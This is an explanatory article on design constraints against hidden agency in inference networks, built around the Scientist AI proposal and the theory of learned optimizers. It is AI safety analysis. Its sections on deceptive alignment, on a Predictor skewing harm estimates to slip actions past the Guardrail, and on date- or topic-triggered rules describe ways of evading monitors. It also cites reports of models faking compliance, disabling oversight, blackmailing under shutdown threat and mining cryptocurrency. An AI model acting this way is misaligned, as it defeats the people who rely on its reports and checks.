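# Architectural constraints meant to limit internal optimization in inference networks

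## Inference networks, hidden agency and the constraints proposed against it

An inference network is a neural network trained to estimate conditional probabilities that would take too much computation to calculate exactly, such as how likely a disease is given a scan, or how likely a claim is to be true given a body of evidence. Training scores the network on its outputs, not on how it produces them, so a large enough network might come to contain an optimizer with an aim of its own, and its probabilities might then be skewed to serve that aim. This could happen even though the network only answers questions, and so looks safer than an AI agent that sends emails and runs code. Researchers have proposed several design constraints to guard against this risk. A network can be built to keep no record of earlier questions, to use a fixed amount of computation, or to output a single number and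 no prose. Several separately trained networks can also answer the same question, or a second system can check the first.

Much of the recent discussion concerns Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. The account of the danger is older and comes from a 2019 paper on learned optimizers. Both rely on a little probability theory, which the example of a wet lawn is enough to explain.

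### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

Suppose the grass is wet in the morning. Rain or the sprinkler could have caused it, and both depend on cloud cover, since cloudy days bring more rain and fewer people water their lawns on them. Matteucci's *Lecture Notes on Machine Learning* gives probabilities for this example. Half of all days are cloudy. The probability of rain is 0.8 on a cloudy day and 0.2 on a clear day, and the probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.1 on a cloudy day and 0.5 on a clear day. To complete the example, we assume the grass is wet with probability 0.99 after both rain and sprinkler, 0.9 after only one of them, and 0 after neither.

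Before anyone looks at the grass, the probability of rain is 0.5. This is the prior. Each hypothesis also assigns a probability to what one then observes, and this is its likelihood: if it rained, wet grass has probability 0.916, and if it did not, 0.378. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the total probability of the observation:

P(rain | wet) = (0.5 × 0.916) / (0.5 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.378) ≈ 0.71

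The result is the posterior, which changes again with more evidence. If a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls to 0.32, partly because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass and partly because sprinklers mostly run on clear days.

Calculating the likelihood of 0.916 requires averaging over whether there are clouds and whether the sprinkler is on, and the total probability of wet grass is a sum over all eight combinations of clouds, sprinkler and rain. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so thirty variables give about a billion and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Some algorithms need much less computation when most variables have no direct link to one another, but in a densely connected model the computation they need also grows exponentially. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,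 2025) uses the same example to show that inferring wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass is hard because one has to consider snow, sleet and every other cause that the question did not mention.

One alternative is to sample combinations at random, in proportion to their probability, and count. Such methods can be very slow and tend to get stuck around one explanation and miss others. Amortized inference does the work in advance. For the lawn, one simulates a million mornings with the easy, forward probabilities, drawing the clouds first, then the sprinkler and the rain, then the grass. About 647,000 of these mornings have wet grass, and it rained on about 458,000 of those. One then trains a network that receives only the state of the grass and outputs a probability q of rain, with a penalty of −log q when it rained and −log(1 − q) when it did not. For wet grass,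 the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.71, which is the posterior. No one has to compute the sum, and after training each answer takes a single pass through the network.

The same method works in principle with a hundred variables. But nobody can compute the exact answer for that many variables to check the network against, and its accuracy is limited by its size and training.

### The Scientist AI

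The design that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, ideally each with its posterior probability. The prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each additional bit in its description. The second part, the inference machine, is an inference network in the sense above. It takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and outputs the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories.

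The averaging has a safety purpose of its own. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one of them predicts that some action will do harm, ordinary training may settle on either, but an average over both still gives a substantial probability of harm.

The paper uses the game of Go to illustrate why the system has two parts. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large network. Describing how the world works may likewise be much easier than answering questions about it, and once a world model exists, it can generate as many synthetic training examples as the computing budget permits, as the simulated mornings did in the lawn example. This was a research plan when it appeared. According to the paper, researchers had tried the relevant training methods only on theories from particular domains that were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading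 language models.

The vocabulary has since changed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the part that returns probabilities the Predictor. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, which the Predictor scores and averages over. A Scaffold, ordinary code that people can audit, surrounds both. It calls the Predictor and decides what to release. One of its checks, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would add to the risk of a specified harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

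The training data also differ from those of a language model. Each sentence from the internet is recorded as a claim made by a particular source, and the Predictor estimates whether the claim is true as a hidden variable. For example, a thousand pages saying the Earth is flat are evidence about the people who wrote them.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the acquisition and use of knowledge, including reasoning. In 2025 they argued that a system needs all three to pose a serious danger of escaping control, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues are more cautious in *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero,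 the organisation that develops the Scientist AI. They write that removing one of the properties substantially reduces the associated risks.

The design keeps intelligence but limits affordances and goal-directedness. It restricts affordances by allowing the inference machine to output only probabilities. This does not reduce affordances to zero, because people act on the answers, and a published forecast can change an election.

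The argument about goal-directedness is more delicate. In the 2025 account, a goal is an arbitrary choice among alternatives, and a system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. But a network's weights persist from one question to the next even when nothing else does, and they could encode a preference. The design therefore depends heavily on how the weights are trained. Training must be consequence-invariant, which means that it never selects a network for the effects its deployed answers would have. Fornasiere and colleagues still allow that the estimator may end up with unstated preferences, and they expect the explicit reasoning that passes between the two parts to make such preferences harder to hide.

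### Search, habit and goal

Internal optimization is a search inside a trained network for outputs that score well on some objective. This definition follows Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* stresses that internal optimization is a matter of a system's inner structure and cannot be inferred from its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that purpose, but the cap itself optimizes nothing.

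Hidden agency is a trained network's tendency to choose outputs for their effects on the world, when its designers did not specify that tendency. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this implicit agency and contrasts it with explicit agency, where a programmer wraps a model in a visible loop that keeps prompting it until a task is done.

People discussing internal optimization and hidden agency can easily confuse three things: a search that serves the current question, a learned tendency to favour some outcome, and a goal that spans many questions. These warrant different levels of concern, and the constraints affect them differently.

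Given wet grass, a dry pavement and a full rain gauge, an inference network might internally search through many possible accounts of the night and keep those that fit the evidence. This is internal optimization, and it is desirable because the search selects for fit with the evidence and ends when the network outputs its answer.

A network can have a consistent bias without running any internal search. For example, a network might put the probability of rain five points too high every morning. Gardeners would then leave their sprinklers off and the water company would save money, even though nothing inside the network represents the water company. The sources classify such biases differently. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that puts double weight on one class has a preference and so shows some goal-directedness. Under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, it is no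 more an optimizer than a bottle cap is, because it does not search.

A network could overstate rain to gardeners, so that they draw less water, and understate it to the managers of a reservoir, so that they release none. When the Guardrail checks either answer, the network could also output a low probability of harm. Each error is small, but together they make the reservoir overflow. Bengio and colleagues address this pattern in the 2026 paper. They restrict their safety argument to harms that require many coordinated deviations from the honest answer, or very large ones, and set aside isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A theorem in the paper bounds the probability that training produces a network that deviates in these harmful ways, under assumptions that need separate scrutiny.

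Their definition of honesty also suggests a way to tell a plain habit from hidden agency. An honest output depends on the prior, the kind of model and the data, not on any preference about the answer's consequences. A test could therefore change those consequences while holding the evidence fixed. A habit like the five-point error would stay the same, while the reservoir network's answers would shift. The test is hard to run cleanly because the network can detect a change in consequences only through the query, and changing the query also changes the evidence.

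As evidence that hidden agency occurs, LawZero cites cases involving language models. In a December 2025 preprint, Alibaba researchers reported that an AI agent had opened a connection to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. In laboratory studies, models faked compliance with new rules, disabled oversight or resorted to blackmail under threat of shutdown, though LawZero concedes that parts of those set-ups were contrived. It traces the behaviour to two stages of training, imitation of human text, whose authors have goals, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for what they achieve. An inference network trained as the Scientist AI plan intends would go through neither stage in that form. The cases therefore support the claim that training can instil drives nobody specified, but they are weak evidence about the Predictor. Showing that it could develop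 hidden agency requires a more general argument.

### Why training might produce an optimizer with a different objective

Hubinger and colleagues supply one, in two steps. Their first step is that training may find it advantageous to build a network that searches.

Training is itself an optimizer: it searches among possible weights for those that score well. It can spend this effort on tuning good reflexes for each kind of situation, or on building a network that works out what to do when it meets the situation. The paper offers a toy model of the trade-off. Let P be the total optimization effort available to training, N the number of situations that each require a different policy, x the effort the network itself applies when it runs, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network capable of x. The effort that reaches each situation is then

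(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more unit of internal search adds one unit of optimization in every kind of situation and takes away f′(x)/N, so it helps as long as f′(x) is below N. If each unit of search took twenty units of training to build, search would help when there were more than twenty kinds of situation. The model makes what the paper presenting it calls "many questionable simplifying assumptions", but it is plausible that a greater variety of situations favours search. Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and a procedure that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

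A network that can store intermediate results should be more likely to learn to search, because it has more time to finish a computation. A penalty on running time should make this less likely. Tasks that involve people may also encourage learned search, because a network that can reason about human planning has most of the machinery it would need to plan.

By these criteria, a general inference network is a strong candidate for internal search. It has to answer questions of every kind, many of them about people, so N is enormous. This isn't alarming in itself, because the search might serve only to answer the question at hand.

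The second step is that a learned search may aim at something other than the training objective. Training scores only the system's outputs, not the internal objective that the search uses to produce them, so any internal objective that yields good outputs on the training examples will score well. In the paper's example, a system learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores. In a maze with a blue door and a few red objects, the system may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

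Training probably produces the wrong objective fairly often, because many more objectives agree with the intended one on the training data than agree with it everywhere, and some of these will be simpler. A proxy objective can also take less computation to pursue. For example, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people care about food and pain; a child who cared only about its descendants would have to work out why it should avoid stubbing its toe. In the worst case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a network with a different objective models the training objective well enough to score highly on it, as a means to its own objective.

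For an inference network, the counterpart of the red door might be the objective "output the probability that a knowledgeable person would assert this", which agrees with "output the probability that this is true" wherever knowledgeable people are right. The Scientist AI's training data separates claims from facts to try to distinguish the two objectives.

Bengio and colleagues also reply that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct posterior, so a network that reached it would have no freedom to serve another aim. The exception is a question whose premise has probability zero, for which any answer is equally good. With finite computation, however, no network reaches that solution, and many different networks will come about equally close. They further argue that hidden agendas put a theory or network at a disadvantage, because ten extra bits of goal-directed instructions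 in a theory cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and computation used for plotting is not available for prediction.

The first half of that argument applies to the theories the world model proposes, but not directly to the weights of the inference network, since no one writes down a description of those and counts its bits. Hubinger and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about simplicity, since they expect pressure towards short descriptions to favour learned search. Both claims can be true, because adding a goal to a theory that works without one makes the theory longer, while replacing a huge table of answers with a search procedure makes the description shorter. Neither paper measures which effect is larger in a real network. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they argue from theory, that the conditions for learned optimizers were very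 poorly understood, and that the systems of the day produced no dangerous ones.

The case for constraints is that, even if nobody can say whether training will produce a network with an objective of its own, designers can try to build the network so that it has little capacity to pursue one.

### The constraints and what to ask of them

| Constraint | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Stateless queries | Outputs that depend on anything other than the current query |
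| Frozen weights and no persistent memory | Changes to the network's parameters during use, and any store that carries information from one task to the next |
| Bounded compute | Computation beyond a fixed budget for each question |
| Narrow outputs | Anything outside a small set of permitted answers, such as a single probability |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | Reliance on an answer that only one network supports |
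| Separate estimator | Reliance on a generated hypothesis that another component has not scored |
| Consequence-invariant training | Selection of a network for the effects its deployed answers would have |

Consequence-invariant training restricts how engineers produce the network, but not its architecture. The table includes it because the other constraints depend on it. If a company keeps retraining a stateless network on its users' reactions, each version is slightly better adapted to producing those reactions, and no single query will reveal the change.

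To judge a constraint, one has to look past its name to exactly what it forbids, what hidden agency it still allows, and what capability the network loses. Suppose the lawn network is stateless. Its answer this morning cannot depend on what anyone asked it yesterday, so it cannot keep a running record of which gardeners believed it. It can still overstate the chance of rain by five points every day, because that error is in the weights. It could even slant its answers differently for the reservoir's managers and the gardeners, if the wording of a query reveals who is asking. Statelessness also means that a user who wants yesterday's weather taken into account has to enter it again. This is a small nuisance for a lawn, but a research project that builds on months of its own results would have to fit all of them into every query.

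## Stateless queries in the Scientist AI design

An agent usually keeps a record of its goals, characteristics and situation, and updates it as it observes more. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that such a record gives a system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world, and may lead to hidden misaligned goals. They therefore design the Scientist AI to keep no record between queries. Each query goes to a "fresh instance", and two identical queries get the same answer. The design allows a network to carry a running summary forward as it reads a long input piece by piece, but resets the summary at the start of the next query.

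Requiring stateless queries is stricter than ruling out what developers of AI agents call long-term memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a long-term store that lasts across sessions from a short-term workspace for the current session. A session may contain many queries, and the Scientist AI has to empty its workspace after each one.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines the Predictor as a fixed function from queries to probabilities, which it rounds to a set number of binary digits. Queries have a maximum length, so in principle one could list every answer in a table before the first query. A footnote adds that the output may not depend on any internal record of earlier queries, and that the Predictor has no writable memory that persists between queries.

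Repeating a query is not a reliable test of whether the system is stateless. Even if a thousand identical queries all get the same answer, a hidden counter could still change the answers after the ten-thousandth call. Engineers can rule this out by establishing that the network has nowhere to store information between queries. The test can also wrongly suggest that the network keeps state. When the Predictor averages over intermediate statements that the Explainer samples at random, two identical queries may get slightly different answers, although neither answer is affected by earlier queries.

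### Does a goal need memory?

Bengio and colleagues justify the constraint by claiming that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state. But the network's weights persist between queries and can encode a preference. Statelessness removes only a changing record of progress, which some goals don't require.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is an example of a reactive policy. It turns the heating on below 20 and off above 20, and it doesn't need yesterday's temperature because the current reading already shows how far the room is from the target. The stateful agent in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses observations to update a memory, which then determines its actions.

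An example in the 2026 paper, which Bengio and colleagues use for another purpose, shows how much a reactive policy can achieve. A whole number z moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor forecasts the direction, and its forecast influences the outcome. If the Predictor gives an upward step a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, z goes up with exactly that probability.

Now suppose the weights contain a rule to answer 3/4 when z is below 50, 1/4 when z is above 50, and 1/2 when z is 50. The value of z then drifts towards 50 by half a unit per query on average. Starting from 0, z reaches 50 after about 100 queries and then spends about 78% of its time within one unit of 50. The Predictor needs no memory to do this, since each query states the current value of z. Every forecast is also accurate, because the world moves to match it.

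Bengio and colleagues exclude this rule by requiring symmetry between equally probable futures, a condition that does not involve memory. A Predictor with that symmetry cannot draw z towards 50 without drawing it just as strongly towards −50, though a rule that draws z towards zero would still satisfy the condition. In the 2026 safety argument, they rest most of the case on how training selects the network and call statelessness a "further mitigation" against strategies that require a persistent state.

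The link between memory and goals has some support from practice. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* presents memory as part of what separates goal-directed agents from stateless text processors, and engineers add it because long tasks go badly without it. This is evidence that memory helps a system pursue a goal when it cannot observe its progress afresh each time, but not that a system without memory has no goals.

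### What a network without memory cannot do

If the network that slants its rain forecasts until the reservoir overflows had a memory, it could adapt to its users. It could give one gardener an 80% chance of rain and another 95%, learn from later queries which one left the sprinkler off, and use the more effective figure from then on. A stateless network cannot do this because nothing inside it changes from one query to the next. Any skill it has at influencing gardeners must come from its training run, whose data were complete before any gardener saw an answer.

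A stateless network also cannot count the queries it has already answered. Suppose that forty false forecasts are enough to make the reservoir overflow, and that any more would attract attention. The network will slant its forty-first forecast just as it slanted the first, unless the query mentions the water level. This makes a harmful pattern cruder and easier to notice.

Statelessness also makes it harder for the network to lie consistently. The false answers behind a harmful plan have to agree with one another and, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, with some cover story. If the reservoir's managers ask about a valve on Monday and about its repair on Tuesday, the network has no record of Monday's false answer and would have to infer it from Tuesday's question. It might succeed, since the same weights produce both answers, but it could contradict itself with each new question.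 Language models have a harmless version of this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language model agents differ from ordinary agents, notes that a model will not recall earlier commitments or preferences unless the user includes them in the query.

A stateless network can change its behaviour only in response to something in the query, such as a date or a kind of question that testers never ask. A system with a clock or a counter, by contrast, could behave well throughout testing and change a month later. Statelessness helps testers, because a query sent during testing gets the same answer that a user will get by sending it next year. But there are far too many possible queries to test them all.

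### One rule applied in thousands of calls

These limits do not affect a rule that needs no history. Suppose a company uses a Predictor as the Guardrail for its AI agents, and the Predictor halves its estimate of harm whenever a query concerns contracts for outside computer servers. The Guardrail blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm above 1%. The correct estimate for actions on this topic is 1.5%, so the Guardrail should block them, but the Predictor outputs 0.75% and they go ahead. Over a year the Guardrail approves 5,000 of these actions, from agents that have no contact with one another, and about 75 do harm. No call depends on another, but they all err in the same direction because they use the same weights.

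The Guardrail in the 2026 paper is harder to get past. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose the honest probabilities are 1.5% and 0.5%, so that releasing the answer roughly triples the odds. If the Predictor halves both figures, the ratio stays almost unchanged, and a Guardrail that blocks any answer that doubles the odds still blocks this one. To get the answer through, the Predictor has to halve only the estimate for release, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5. The Predictor doesn't need memory to do this either, because each query specifies whether to assume a release or a refusal.

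Bengio and colleagues give an example in which training seems extremely unlikely to produce such a rule. A Predictor serves as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. Suppose that 1% of networks with about the same training loss make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of networks that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

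They present this as a heuristic, and their theorem does not assume independence. Under the server-contract rule, the errors are not independent, because that single rule generates all of them. The probability of making every error then depends on how often training produces the rule. If one network in a million contained it, one in a million would make all the errors, whether the plan needed ten or ten thousand.

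The rule's weakness is that it gives a wrong answer to every query on its topic. Training penalises it wherever the training queries cover that topic, and the 2026 design requires at least a set share of those queries to be safety-relevant. Auditors could also catch the rule after deployment. If the estimate of 0.75% were right, 5,000 actions would lead to 37 or 38 harmful outcomes, give or take about six, so a count of 75 would be far outside the expected range. But the audit works only for harms that appear soon enough to be counted, and only if people can tolerate several dozen of them.

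Researchers have deliberately put conditional rules into networks. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses "model organisms", which are language models built to misbehave. One of them has a behaviour with a narrow trigger. It answers with the letter of an option, and one of the options is the planted wrong answer. To remove the behaviour, the researchers train the model with a reward of +1 when it ends on the correct option and −1 when it ends on the planted one, and they discard any attempt that ends elsewhere. For an organism with a broader trigger, a second language model rates each reply for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescale the rating to between −1 and +1.

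A rule of this kind needs no memory, because the trigger comes with the query. The researchers look for a removal that survives fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. They describe this as a realistic need for developers, which suggests that suppressed behaviour can return.

The work supports the claim that weights can store a conditional policy, but because people planted these behaviours, it doesn't indicate how often training would produce one that nobody asked for. The people who removed the behaviour could assign the reward of −1 because they knew which option was planted. Examiners of a Predictor would lack this advantage, since they wouldn't know in advance that server contracts were the topic to test.

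### State that returns through the query

Statelessness restricts a network only to the extent that its queries leave history out. Take a system with a memory m that starts at m₀. After each observation o it updates the memory by a fixed rule u, and it then computes its answer from the memory by another fixed rule g:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, oₜ), answer = g(mₜ)

If a stateless network receives the whole sequence o₁, o₂, …, oₜ in one query and has enough computation, it can apply u from the beginning, arrive at the same mₜ and return the same answer. It can therefore do everything that the system with memory can do.

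*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as "stateless function approximators" that start every call from scratch, with only the text they are given. A chatbot conversation seems continuous because the program around the model resends the earlier messages with each call. An AI agent works in much the same way, with its past actions and their results included in the text.

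Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that feeding the Scientist AI's outputs and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent, and they say they want to avoid this. They also warn that a user could do it, even unintentionally, by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to reach some goal and carries out the answers. The network inside such a program would still be stateless in the sense of the 2026 footnote.

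History can also enter a query without anyone deciding to add a memory. Dates are the simplest case, and they are common in the Scientist AI's data format because every record of a claim includes its source and the time of the claim. A date alone is enough for a network's answers to change after a certain time. If the date of a safety inspection was public before training ended, a rule in the weights could give honest answers to queries dated before the inspection and slanted answers to queries dated after it.

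Under the 2026 plan, a newly imported document has to go through the same conversion as the training data, so that "the valve is safe" becomes a record that this claim appeared in a certain report. Bengio and colleagues expect this to offer some protection against text presented as an instruction. The conversion does not remove the information, so a report that quotes the Predictor's earlier answer, or describes what an engineer did because of it, can still bring information about that answer into a later query.

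A system's surroundings can therefore serve as a partial memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent state, distinguishes the state an agent carries forward from its external commitments, such as messages, payments, files and database rows, which the agent does not fully own once it has made them. A stateless Predictor carries nothing forward, but people still write messages and files in response to its answers, and a later query may include them. Earlier outputs can also contain information that human readers do not notice, so a query that quotes them may restore more state than it appears to.

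Retraining can reintroduce state, though more slowly. Even with consequence-invariant training, the 2026 plan allows the larger dataset for the next version to include records of the consequences of a Predictor's answers.

In one case the designers have a safety reason to add history themselves. A Guardrail that checks each answer separately can approve a series of answers that are dangerous together. Suppose it accepts any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 1%. If the effects multiply, 500 accepted answers could raise the odds about 145-fold. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues requires the whole series of releases to stay within a limit, and they note that checking each answer does not guarantee this. They leave remedies to future work, including a fixed allowance for each release and a running budget of risk.

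A running risk budget requires a record, but the Predictor doesn't need access to it. The Scaffold can keep the total and stop releasing answers when the budget runs out. This is enough if the risks simply add up, but it doesn't help with answers that are harmless alone and dangerous in combination, such as one about a valve last week and one about a pump today. To recognise the combination, the Predictor needs last week's exchange in its input, and the 2026 definitions allow the Guardrail's context to include past queries. The Guardrail can then assess long-run effects, but its queries also contain the information about progress that statelessness was supposed to withhold.

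### Leaving the AI out of the question

Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden agent that works out its situation from clues in the query. Their main precaution is to leave any reference to the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, they would stipulate that the AI is in a sandbox or has no connection to the world, so that the network estimates probabilities for a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect.

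A question about rain and wet grass can easily leave out the AI, which removes the most direct clue to what the network is. But this precaution does not affect a rule that responds to server contracts, because that rule does not refer to the network. A very capable network might also infer what it is from the form of the question, since an AI trained to explain the world would presumably have hypotheses about AI systems and the queries people send them.

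The Guardrail cannot use the precaution, because its queries have to mention the system's output and its effects. Each query is about how the probability of harm would change if the system released a particular answer. False answers would also do more damage on these queries than on any others.

The stipulation fails there for the same reason. A Guardrail that assumed its answers had no influence could not estimate the harm they would do. On other questions, the stipulation can help an honest Predictor avoid self-fulfilling forecasts if the hypothetical world does not contradict the training data. Its effect on a dishonest network is doubtful, because it is just another sentence in the query, and a network with a conditional rule in its weights could process that sentence and still apply the rule.

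Bengio and colleagues extend the same idea to the design of real experiments. A system proposing experiments that should reduce uncertainty about a scientific hypothesis might suggest tampering with the source of the information. The researchers would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. This protects against a plan that appears openly in a proposal. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they consider a harder case, in which a malicious process in the weights produces plausible explanations while underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They rely on the training objective, which penalises the false estimates, and on the argument that such networks are rare.

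## Frozen weights and no memory in cumulative research

Suppose a laboratory runs ten batches of 100 trials to estimate how often a chemical reaction succeeds, and the true success rate is near 0.5. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n trials with success rate p. An estimate from all 1,000 trials has a standard error of about 0.016. If a system can use only the latest batch, its estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and its tenth estimate is no more precise than its first. The difference between success rates of 0.50 and 0.55 is about three standard errors with the full record but only one with a single batch.

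Ordinary code can easily prevent this loss by counting the successes and trials so far and including both counts in each query. A network with frozen weights and no memory of its own can then estimate the success rate as well as a system that stores every outcome. The counts are enough because the trials are independent and share one success rate, so the order of the outcomes adds no information about it.

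Open-ended research has no known short summary that keeps everything a project might need. Suppose the laboratory changed its chemical supplier after the fifth batch, and the success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The running counts still show about 500 successes in 1,000 trials, which gives an estimate of 0.5 with a small standard error. If a chemist later suspects the supplier, those counts can't show whether the rate changed. Separate totals for the two halves would have shown a difference of 0.2, or more than six standard errors. A short summary contains what its author expected to need, but a new hypothesis can make almost any discarded detail relevant, such as the temperature of the room or the reason for throwing out a sample.

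### The cost of rereading

The laboratory could instead keep the full record and include it in every query. Say a project produces 100 batches of results, each 10,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. A system with a memory reads each batch once, which comes to 1 million tokens. A stateless system reads one batch for its first query, two for its second and all 100 for its last:

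10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,000 × 5,050 = 50.5 million tokens

Rereading multiplies the work for n batches by (n + 1)/2, so the extra work grows with the project. Language model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but this doesn't shorten the queries. The last query is a million tokens long, and the Predictor in the Scientist AI design has a maximum query length.

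Most systems that use language models for research try to avoid both extremes. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes programs to solve a problem, tests them and tries to improve on them. Ordinary code logs every program and its result. The language model keeps a short notebook of what it has tried, what it learned and what looks promising, and rewrites it after each experiment. Before writing the next program, the model reads the notebook and the latest experiment, and it can retrieve up to five items from the log.

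On 49 computer-science problems, this system beat the strongest of three rivals by about 6 points out of 100 at a similar cost, with each of two language models. On a circle-packing problem, it was best and cheapest with one of the models, but with the other a rival scored higher at half the cost. The rivals also store earlier programs and show the model a selection, so these results compare ways of organising a memory and don't show what a system loses without one.

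### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the code that connects a model to a task and determines what text the model receives at each step. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and got very different scores.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it resembles a research project in miniature: what the player learns from one move is useful only if it is still available on the next. The scoring compares the number of actions with that of human players, which penalises a system that keeps repeating its exploration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores below for the semi-private set of games, and the last column is the difference between them:

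| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction. Its runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness.

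An earlier experiment suggests why this matters so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, but kept a record of moves and brief notes. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI sells the service that provides both settings and recommends it in the same article, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra are consistent with this finding. When both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with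 the Provider Adapter.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% does not measure the value of memory. The two runs differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness, though at equal effort the gap is still between 36 and 81 points. More importantly, both harnesses give Astra a memory. The Standard harness lets it keep notes, so the table compares two ways of remembering and includes no run in which Astra has only the current screen.

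The Provider Adapter also changes both retained reasoning and compaction, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The bottom row is puzzling because, if "none" means that Astra writes no private reasoning, there is none to retain, and compaction or some other difference has to explain the 61.5-point gap. Training matters too, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on. A model that had practised writing notes for itself might lose much less.

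Even the claim of rapid progress between models depended on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a system can perform much worse when it has to reconstruct its earlier thinking from a sparse record. More reasoning on each move didn't make up for this. Astra scored 34 points lower with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort than with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort. But the games are short and have fixed rules, and the retained material has to last for only one game, whereas a research programme has to carry results across months and between problems.

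### Removing the store of earlier programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, comes closer to that kind of research. A user supplies an initial program and code that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then takes a promising program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, including a few other programs as inspiration. It runs and scores the new program, saves it with its score, and repeats the cycle. The search does not train the language models, so its progress accumulates in the database.

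*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) tested the importance of this database by removing it. In the "No evolution" version, the language model receives the same initial program every time. The full system did better than this version at both finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging as many spheres as possible around a central one. The paper reports three runs of each version as curves, without a table of figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

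In one of their examples, the changes that led to faster matrix multiplication took 15 successive edits. Suppose a model has to find 15 such edits in order, with a 1 in 100 chance of finding the next one on each attempt, and that every correct edit raises the score. If the system saves each success, it needs about 1,500 attempts. If it always starts again from the initial program, it has to make all 15 edits in one attempt, which would take about 10³⁰ attempts. The real difference must be far smaller, because a language model can make several related changes at once. Still, even a small memory of partial successes can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible.

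However, "no evolution" removes not only memory but also the earlier programs' scores and the selection of the best ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) repeats this kind of ablation with an openly available language model and likewise finds that the full method wins on every benchmark, but it also removes all of these together. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) comes closer to testing them separately. Hiding the scores from the language model while still showing it the best earlier programs left performance about the same, but showing it randomly chosen programs with their scores made performance collapse. A full archive is therefore of little use to a system that cannot select the right programs from it.

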